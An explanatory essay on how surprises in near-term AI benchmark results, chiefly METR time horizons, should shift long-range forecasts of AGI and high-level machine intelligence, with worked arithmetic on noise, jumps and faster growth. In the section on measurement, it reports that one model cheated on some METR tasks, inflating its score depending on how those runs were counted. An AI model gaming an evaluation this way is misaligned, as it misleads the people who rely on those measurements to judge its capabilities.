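# How near-term AI surprises should change long-range AI forecasts

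## Short-range and long-range AI forecasts, and what it means for one to be sticky

Short-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) look a year or two ahead, for example to estimate the best score on a particular test. Long-range forecasts look decades ahead, for example to estimate when machines will be able to do any work that people do. Short-range forecasts can be checked soon, and in recent years many have underestimated progress. Most long-range forecasts can't be checked yet. A forecaster whose short-range forecast was wrong has to decide what that error implies, if anything, for a date in the 2040s.

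One such error concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament estimated when an AI system would win a gold medal. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters, people with proven accuracy in earlier contests of this kind, had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and its subject experts 8.6%. The same people also estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas, would arrive by 2030. The superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. After July 2025 the superforecasters had some reason to raise their 1%, but contest mathematics is a small part of what AGI would have to do, and it is far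 from obvious by how much they should raise it.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

A forecast such as "AGI in 2033" is shorthand for a set of probabilities, one for each period in which a milestone might arrive. A milestone is a stated level of AI capability with an uncertain arrival date. The median date is the year in which the total probability, added up from today, reaches 50%. The remaining time is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the median date.

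Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, shows the full probability distribution for a forecast. In late October 2025, the median for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. That range extends less than five years before the median but twelve years after it. Long-range forecasts are often skewed this way because a milestone that hasn't been reached can't arrive before today but can be delayed for a very long time.

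Surveys reconstruct such a curve from a few answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each researcher in 2023 for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves and took the median date from the average. Such long-range dates are less precise than they look, because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The median date for human-level machines was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

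Short-range forecasts mostly concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A surprise is the gap, in either direction, between a result and what the forecaster expected by that date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 volunteers' one-year forecasts with the outcomes. On Cybench, a collection of professional cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that the misses over the 18 months to October 2026 were mostly underestimates. One of its examples is a long-range forecast from a December 2024 survey, in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem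 on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions with million-dollar rewards, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

### Who makes the forecasts

Much of the evidence on long-range dates comes from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, among people who publish at the leading AI venues. The newest results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. The number of respondents also changes between surveys, from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, so a shift between those two surveys reflects both changed minds and new respondents.

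Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that came due soon after they answered, and many have no background in AI. Repeated panels have put the same questions to them and to AI experts, so we can directly compare how each group revises its forecasts.

On open platforms such as Metaculus, users can enter or change a prediction on any day, so the combined forecast can react to news within hours. But participants are self-selected. Most of the 421 volunteers in Epoch AI's comparison came through social media and a newsletter. They were largely junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

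A few forecasters publish a model, a set of equations that turns measured trends into a date. The best known are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project. At first, their main input was the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. This is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. When a model's date changes, an outsider can see which input changed it and dispute that input, which is seldom possible with a survey answer.

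### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Two of the milestones in this literature come from the AI Impacts surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service.

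An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it, or nearly. But in the 2023 survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents reached the FAOL question after estimating when truck drivers, surgeons and other single occupations would be automated. The 69-year gap between two descriptions of nearly the same event is larger than the change in either date between any two of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

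AGI is worse, because each forecaster brings a different definition:

- Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls experts and superforecasters repeatedly, wants a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.
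- Metaculus requires, among other feats, that one system reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask hard questions designed to unmask it. A prediction market that mirrors the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets out the criteria.
- In the 2022 tournament the question turned on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

The panel's definition leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes, while the Metaculus criteria include a robotics test, so a machine could meet one set years before the other. Some of the gap between one forecaster's 2033 and another's 2050 therefore exists because they are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues add that researchers tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will affect the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect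 on jobs until 2045" can both be right.

Even a single label can mean different things in different sources. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models, attribute an older, weaker definition of HLMI to the 2023 survey, under which machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Epoch AI reports its volunteers' median of 2030 as the date when machines beat people at every task, seemingly including physical ones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same median for HLMI, but defines it as superiority at every cognitive task.

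Forecasts can differ as much in their conditions as in their definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert in spring 2026 dated AGI to 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Those dates apply only if most panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and moves the year in which the total reaches 50% to the late 2050s, though this is rough because both figures are medians across a group. The panel's 2050 is also not directly comparable with the researcher survey's 2047, because the panel's date is for non-physical work and holds only if AGI arrives this century, while the survey's is for all work and assumes only that science continues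 without major disruption.

Following one forecaster, or one group, through time avoids most of this trouble, provided the question stays the same.

### Three measures of a revision

A revision is a change a forecaster makes to an earlier forecast of the same event. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might have a median date of 2045 for some milestone and give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. After a year of fast progress, the forecaster might move the median date to 2043 and raise the chance of arrival by 2030 to 18%.

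| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2045 | 2043 | 2 years earlier |
| Remaining time | 20 years | 17 years | 15% shorter |
| Probability of arrival by 2030 | 10% | 18% | 1.8 times as high |

Calendar years are the easiest measure to read, and newspapers use them. But a one-year shift counts the same whether the forecast date is near or far, which makes forecasters with near and far dates hard to compare. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than all its software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That is a shift of a year and a half, compared with two years for the invented forecaster. But Kokotajlo's remaining time fell from almost four years to a little over two, a cut of about 40%, compared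 with 15% for the invented forecaster.

Remaining time corrects for distance, but it also shrinks by a year every year when the forecast doesn't change. If the invented forecaster had kept the date at 2045, the remaining time in 2026 would still have fallen by 5%, to 19 years, so only two of the three lost years reflect new beliefs. Old predictions of AGI show the opposite pattern: on the limited data that Sarma and colleagues cite, forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. A forecaster who always answers "in 20 years" has a constant remaining time and a median date that moves a year later every year.

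The probability of arrival by a fixed year can change while the median date stays the same, because the median depends only on how much probability lies on either side of it. Suppose the invented forecaster had moved eight percentage points from the years 2031 to 2045 to the years before 2030. The chance of arrival by 2030 would still have risen from 10% to 18%, a large change for anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival, but the median would have stayed at 2045.

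This measure depends heavily on the year chosen. The invented forecaster's probability nearly doubles for 2030, but for 2045 it rises only from 50% to perhaps 54% or 55%, if probability accrues at a fairly steady pace through the 2030s and early 2040s. Near-term dates attract attention because their probabilities change more, and forecasters who expect a milestone soon often state their views as the chance that it arrives by such a date. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

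A sticky forecast is a long-range forecast that hardly moves when related near-term forecasts do. The term is descriptive and does not imply a mistake. The invented forecaster looks fairly sticky when measured by the median date, since two years out of twenty is easy to overlook, but responsive when measured by the 2030 probability. The reverse also happens when someone brings a median date forward from 2070 to 2050 but leaves the chance of arrival by 2030 at 1%. Anyone who claims that AI researchers or superforecasters ignore surprises therefore has to specify which of these numbers did not change.

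### Whether distant dates move too little

The panel that dated AGI to 2050 also answered a short-range question in the same weeks, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected the METR time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected for the year had already happened with more than seven months left.

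A forecaster who revises less than the evidence warrants is underreacting, and one who revises more is overreacting. The unchanged 2050 date could reflect underreaction, or a sound judgment that the evidence had little bearing on AGI. Epoch AI points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still hold late dates for HLMI, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Telling these cases apart requires a standard, independent of the forecasts, for how far a surprise of a given size should move a distant date, given what the forecaster believed beforehand.

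## How far a surprise should move a distant date: the arithmetic

The simplest standard treats a milestone as a distance to cover at a certain speed. Let x be the level that a capability has reached, x* the level at which the milestone arrives, and g the growth per year. If the speed stays constant, the time left is

T = (x* − x) / g

The METR time horizon has grown by repeated doubling, so x counts doublings. A rise from 1.5 to 3 hours adds one to x, and so does a rise from 3 to 6. At two doublings a year, a milestone that needs ten more doublings is five years away.

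Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built a model around this idea. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. They started from METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and assumed it would double every 4.5 months, or 2.7 times a year. They disagreed about x*. Jurkovic's central estimate was tasks that take a person a month and a half, and Lifland's was tasks that take ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. But Lifland's is about 16 doublings from the starting point and Jurkovic's about 10, so at a constant doubling rate the two dates are less than two and a half years apart. As long as the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, even a very uncertain threshold gives a fairly definite date.

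The panel that dated AGI to 2050 also gave forecasts that imply a speed of progress. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about one every seven months (1.7 a year). The median superforecaster's 3.5 hours implies nearly the same speed, and the public's 3 hours implies a slightly lower one.

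The panel's longer forecasts imply a much lower speed. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so at 1.7 doublings a year AI would reach it in the autumn of 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies about a third of a doubling a year after 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so it may be that no single expert gave both forecasts. But if the typical expert did expect the trend to flatten soon, a fast result in May would have been weak evidence about the 2040s, and the formula with a constant g overstates how far that expert's distant date should move.

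### Noise, a jump or faster growth

On the expected path, the time horizon on 8 May would have been about 1.6 hours. METR's figure of 3.1 hours was 0.96 doublings higher. How far this surprise should move a distant date depends on why it happened.

If the surprise was noise, the true level is still on the old path and no date moves.

If the surprise was a one-off jump, x is 0.96 higher than expected but its growth rate g is still 1.7 per year. Every later threshold arrives just under seven months (0.96/1.7 years) sooner, whether it was due in 2028 or 2060.

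If growth has become faster, more distant dates move more. A threshold d doublings away was d/g years off and is now d/g′ years off, where g and g′ are the old and new growth rates in doublings a year. The table shows a rise from 1.7 to 2.1 doublings a year, with distances counted from the 3.1 hours that METR measured.

| Reading of the May result | Threshold 10 doublings away | Threshold 30 doublings away |
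|---|---|---|
| Noise | no change | no change |
| One-off jump | 0.6 years earlier | 0.6 years earlier |
| Faster growth, effect of the new speed alone | 1.1 years earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Jump and faster growth together | 1.7 years earlier | 3.9 years earlier |

Doubling 3.1 hours ten times gives a task of about a year and a half of work. Doubling it thirty times gives a task of more than a million working years, which isn't meant literally but stands for a milestone far beyond anything METR's tasks cover.

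A jump brings every date forward by the same number of years, while faster growth cuts the time remaining to each date by the same percentage, here 19%. With faster growth, someone who forecasts a milestone for 2029 and someone who forecasts one for 2050 can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still revise their dates by very different numbers of years.

The large shifts in the right-hand column occur only if the faster growth lasts. At 2.1 doublings a year, the threshold 30 doublings away is still 14 years off, and the 3.4-year shift builds up over that whole period. If growth runs at 2.1 doublings a year for two years and then falls back to 1.7, the gain is 0.8 of a doubling, and every later date moves by less than six months. So a temporary spurt has the same effect on distant dates as a jump. Two forecasters can therefore agree that progress is now faster but disagree about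 the 2040s because one expects the cause of the speed-up, such as rising spending on a new training method, to run out.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that growth would speed up by itself, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the series 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on adds up to 45 months, so no threshold, however high, is more than 45 months away. Cutting the first doubling to 4 months lowers that ceiling to 40 months, so the faster start moves no date by more than five months. A one-time jump in level still moves all later dates by an equal amount, provided the speed of growth depends only on the level reached.

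Forecasters can also change the threshold, x*. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought forward their dates for an automated coder in April 2026, they shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They also report that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. In the constant-speed formula, starting from 1.5 hours, his shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months and the lower threshold by another six. His published median, which comes from a fuller model that includes acceleration, moved by about a year and a half. Forecasters who lower x* take a result as evidence that the milestone is easier than it had seemed. Raising x* is just as legitimate when a system reaches the old threshold and still can't do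 the job.

### What one measurement can settle

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the success rate is 80%, or 50% for the figure newspapers usually quote.

The curve becomes unreliable at long time horizons because METR has few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. On the day METR added Mythos to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. The newsletter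 Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The scoring rules can matter even more than the sampling error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out and over 270 if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, and the lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or 2.7 years of progress at the panel's speed.

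The May figure of 3.1 hours is more reliable than these, since METR has many more tasks of a few hours than of a few days. Some errors also don't affect surprises. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error raises or lowers all models' time horizons together, so it changes the distance left by up to 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the panel's speed, but doesn't make a new model look better than the last one.

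The timing of releases is a bigger problem for the May result. The best time horizon stays flat until a company publishes a better model, then jumps. Suppose the underlying speed is 1.7 doublings a year and a record-breaking model appears every four months. Each jump is then 0.57 of a doubling. A forecaster who draws a smooth path from just before a jump will be surprised by most of that amount a few days later, even though the trend has not changed. The panel started from the 20 April value of 1.5 hours, just before a jump, so this could explain more than half of the 0.96.

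Faster growth cannot explain much of it. Only 18 days separate the two figures, and even at twice the panel's speed the time horizon would have grown by 0.17 of a doubling in that time. The point generalizes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that growth is 1.7 doublings a year, give or take 0.5, and that a single reading can be off by about 0.6 of a doubling. If t is the time in years over which the surprise built up, the share of it to put down to growth is

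0.5²t² / (0.5²t² + 0.6²)

If a surprise took a year to build up, the share is 41%, and a gap of 0.96 should raise the estimate of g from 1.7 to about 2.1, as in the table. If the surprise comes after 18 days, the share is below 1%, and the estimate should rise only to 1.73. So on 9 May the panel's experts had good reason to move their dates by a few months, but this result alone gave them very little reason to move them by years.

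Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, made a much larger revision after a surprise of about the same size. In mid-January the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. That forecast implies about 2.35 doublings a year. On 20 February METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which it corrected on 3 March to about 12 hours, one doubling above Cotra's path for late February. Treating this as a one-time jump, with growth continuing at the same rate, would have doubled the year-end forecast to 48 hours. By early March, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Getting there from 12 hours takes about three doublings in ten months, or 3.7 a year, so Cotra had also raised the growth rate by more than half. The measurement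 alone could not support that, because the bottom of its confidence interval was barely above the January level. But Cotra also relied on evidence that the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the suite's 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and that agents had built working programs, such as a compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

### The measurements later in 2026

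The panel expected slower progress than in the recent past. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The panel's 1.7 doublings a year is one every 216 days, close to the long-run average. A forecaster who extrapolated the 2025 rate would have expected about 5.5 hours by the end of 2026, compared with the panel's 3.4. The May result would still have surprised this forecaster by 0.91 of a doubling, but at 2.7 doublings a year that is only four months of progress. An extra doubling saves less time for a forecaster who already expects faster progress.

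METR published its next broad update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. If that rate replaced the panel's 1.7 doublings a year and lasted, a threshold 10 doublings away would come 2.9 years sooner, and one 30 doublings away would come 8.6 years sooner.

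A rough calculation can separate the jump from the growth that followed. If a working week is 40 hours and the success rate is 50%, the time horizon rose from 5 hours in December 2025 to 40 in November 2026. That is three doublings in 11 months, which agrees well with the reported speed. But the rise includes February's jump to 12 hours. Growth from 12 to 40 hours is 1.7 doublings in nine months, or 2.3 a year, almost exactly the speed that Cotra assumed in January. On these figures, the surprise relative to Cotra's forecast was a jump, and the year should end near 50 hours, close to the 48 that the jump reading gives and well short of 100. For the panel, which had assumed 1.7 doublings a year, the surprise was both a jump and faster growth. This split is sensitive to the February estimate. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 8 hours rather than 12, which is well inside its confidence interval,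 growth since February was 3.1 doublings a year.

Other evidence also points to a mixture. METR had access to unpublished data on Anthropic's models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted the published points and found that a single jump with the arrival of the Mythos models could not explain them, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted well.

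A speed-up like this would matter even for very distant dates if it lasted. Growth 1.3 times as fast cuts the remaining time to any milestone by 23%, twice as fast by 50% and three times as fast by 67%. A milestone 24 years away would therefore arrive between 5.5 and 16 years sooner. METR's estimate was the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027.

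Growth looks slower when measured on the companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimate of the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the work their models do internally. METR had no measurement, so Naam reconstructed the estimate from general benchmark scores, which gave 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take two years at the 3.3 a year that Faisal reports and four at the panel's speed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the METR trend. If so, x and g are both lower for real work than for METR's tasks, and both differences push the date later. The formula shows how many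 years this disagreement would add, but whether benchmarks track a distant milestone at all is a separate question.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The 80% time horizon rose from 15 minutes in March 2025 to 3.1 hours in May 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in 14 months, or about 3.1 a year, but the first doubling, from 15 to 30 minutes, was relatively easy. Leaving it out lowers the speed to about 2.3 doublings a year. This is a reason to distrust speeds that include the early stretch, but it doesn't account for the growth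 later in 2026, when time horizons were already in the range where each doubling is about equally hard.

### The general rule

A forecaster rarely knows whether a surprise was noise, a jump or faster growth, but can average the effects of all three on a distant date. Pass-through is the number of years that the distant date moves for each year by which a near-term result beats its forecast. It is 0 for noise and 1 for a jump. For faster growth, it is the time remaining until the distant milestone divided by the time until the near result, because faster growth shortens both by the same percentage. If the near result was due in 1 year and the distant milestone in 20, faster growth that brings the first forward by a tenth of a year brings the second forward by two years, a pass-through of 20.

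The right pass-through is the average of these numbers, weighted by how much of the variance in near-term surprises each cause accounts for. Suppose that noise accounts for half the variance, jumps for 40% and lasting changes in speed for 10%. The pass-through is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.4 years per year. Lasting changes in speed contribute 2 of those 2.4 years, although they cause only a tenth of the variance. In this example, a forecaster should move a distant date by more than the surprise itself, even though noise is the largest cause of surprises.

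A more general version doesn't require a list of causes. Imagine all the futures that a forecaster considers possible, and let N be the number of years by which the near result comes early in each and D the number of years by which the distant milestone does. The best straight-line prediction of D from N has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of N, which simplifies to

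pass-through = correlation × (spread of the distant date ÷ spread of the near result)

Spread here means the standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the center. The correlation runs from 0, if an early result gives no information about the distant milestone, to 1, if it determines the date completely. The formula divides the surprise by the normal spread of such results, multiplies by the correlation to keep only the fraction that carries over, and multiplies by the spread of the distant date to get a shift in years.

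If a distant date has a spread of 15 years, a near result has a spread of 1 year and the correlation between them is 0.2, the pass-through is 0.2 × 15/1, or 3. A result that comes one year early should bring the distant date forward by three years. But the forecaster is hardly more certain than before, because the news removes only 4% of the variance (the square of the correlation), which reduces the spread from 15 years to 14.7.

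| Correlation | Shift per year of surprise | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 years | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 years | 1% |
| 0.2 | 3 years | 4% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 years | 25% |

By this rule, greater uncertainty about a distant date is a reason to move it more, although forecasters sometimes defend a fixed date by pointing out how little anyone knows about the 2040s. Doubling the spread of the distant date to 30 years, with the same correlation, doubles the pass-through to 6. When the spread is wide, even weak evidence should move the date noticeably. A correlation near zero can justify keeping the date fixed, but that is a claim about the link between the near result and the milestone and needs its own argument.

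The panel's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how low that correlation would have to be. The middle half of the median expert's probability for AGI spans 26 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 years if the distribution is bell-shaped. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, used as a stand-in for uncertainty about the near result, implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. The May surprise of 0.96 doublings was therefore about 1.1 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2, it should have moved the AGI date by more than four years, and with 0.05 by about one. A shift of under six months requires a correlation below about 0.025. A forecaster who answers in multiples of five years could round away a shift of up to two and a half years, so an unchanged answer of 2050 is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.1.

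The estimate depends on imperfect inputs. Cotra's range concerns a different success rate and a result 11 months ahead, and the distribution for AGI is skewed. The correlation also has to allow for results jumping when new models are released. A reading taken 18 days into a forecast is weaker evidence about AGI than one at the end of the year, and a correlation of 0.2 may well be too high for it. If a result that comes a year early should bring a date forward by three years, one that comes a year late should push it back by three.

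### Why a median date can stand still and then jump

The pass-through rule gives smooth revisions because it assumes a distribution with a single peak. Many forecasters instead think in terms of separate routes to AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to route A, in which scaling up present methods is enough and AGI arrives between 2027 and 2035, and 60% to route B, in which AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet and arrives between 2040 and 2070. Within each range, every date is equally likely.

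The median date is then 2045. Route A supplies 40% of the probability by 2035, and the first five years of route B, at two points a year, add the ten points needed to reach 50%.

Now several surprises arrive, each weak evidence for A because it is 1.2 times as likely if A is true as if B is. For each surprise, the forecaster multiplies the odds on A by 1.2. The odds start at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the first surprise raises them to 0.8, which is a probability of 44%.

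| Surprises so far | Probability of arrival by 2035 | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2045 | 2045.4 |
| 1 | 44% | 2043 | 2044.3 |
| 2 | 49% | 2040.6 | 2043.2 |
| 3 | 54% | 2034.5 | 2042.2 |
| 4 | 58% | 2033.9 | 2041.1 |

Every surprise is equally strong, and the probability by 2035 and the mean date both change by nearly equal steps. The median, however, moves by 2 years, then 2.4, then 6.1, then 0.6. The third move is the largest because that surprise raised the weight of route A past 50%, and the median moved across the years from 2035 to 2040, when the forecaster thinks arrival is impossible.

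How far each surprise moves the median depends on how much probability lies near it. For small changes, the shift is roughly the probability that crosses the median divided by the probability per year there. After the first surprise, 3.7 more points lie before 2045, and route B now supplies 1.85 points a year, so the median moves by two years. Once the median is inside route A, where each year holds about seven points, the same evidence moves it by a few months. The gap holds no probability, so the median jumps across it. The panel's distribution is closer to the first case. It holds about 2.3 points a year between 2039 and 2050, so bringing the 2050 median forward by one year requires shifting more than two percentage points from after 2050 to before it.

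If the invented forecaster were surveyed for a median date before the first surprise and again after the second, the two answers would differ by 4.4 years. If the second survey came after the third surprise instead, they would differ by 10.5 years.

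## What a benchmark result can and cannot say about a distant milestone

The correlation in the pass-through rule determines whether a surprise should move a distant forecast by months or years. Nobody can measure it because no distant milestone has arrived yet, so forecasters have to argue for a value. One way is to split the path from a test score to a milestone into three links. A score partly reflects general ability, general ability partly carries over to real work, and success at real work is some evidence of when machines will do all of it. If each link depends only on the one before, the correlation for the whole path is the product of the three. With 0.6 for the first link and 0.5 for each of the others, it is 0.15. If the distant date has a spread of 15 years and the near result has a spread of one year, the pass-through is 2.25 years for each year of surprise. Lowering the correlation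 for any one link lowers the pass-through in proportion.

### Lifland and Erdil

According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil trusts benchmarks less as a guide to HLMI than Eli Lifland does. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. When he described the disagreement, his median date for AGI was around 2031, much earlier than Erdil's.

Their positions fit the pass-through rule if we account for how likely the milestone is to lie on the scale that benchmarks measure. A surprise has its full effect on the date if the milestone lies on that scale and none otherwise, so each forecaster should multiply the pass-through by that probability. With the pass-through of 2.4 from the earlier example of noise, jumps and faster growth, a forecaster who is 80% sure that the milestone lies on the scale should use 1.9, and one who is 10% sure should use 0.24.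 If a result comes a year early, the first should move the date almost two years earlier and the second about three months earlier.

More benchmark results won't settle the disagreement over when HLMI will arrive. In Epoch AI's comparison, the volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone who expects both high scores and a late HLMI also has no reason to revise their forecast when the high scores arrive.

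Evidence about how useful models are can help distinguish between short and long AI timelines. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this observation, except that revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

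### Scores that rise without the ability behind them

Companies train for the tests that people watch. Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, first in its model announcements, and some people's job is to raise the score. Several of Epoch AI's volunteers gave this as a reason to expect a high result in 2025. The harder a company trains for one test, the less the score reflects its models' ability on anything else.

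But a forecaster who expects this training already allows for it, so only unexpected training can produce a misleading surprise. The training therefore lowers the correlation less than it first seems to. On SWE-bench Verified, the companies trained hard and the result was still seven points below the median forecast.

A benchmark near saturation can hide large improvements. Together, the models that Epoch AI has run on SWE-bench Verified have solved 87% of its problems at least once, and between 5% and 10% of the problems probably contain errors. A best score of 80.9% therefore leaves little room, and a much better model would score only slightly higher. Tests of AI research have the same problem. LessWrong contributor wunan points out that Anthropic described all its tests of this kind as close to saturation. A small surprise on a nearly saturated test is weak evidence that little has changed,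 so forecasters who rely on such tests will tend to revise too little.

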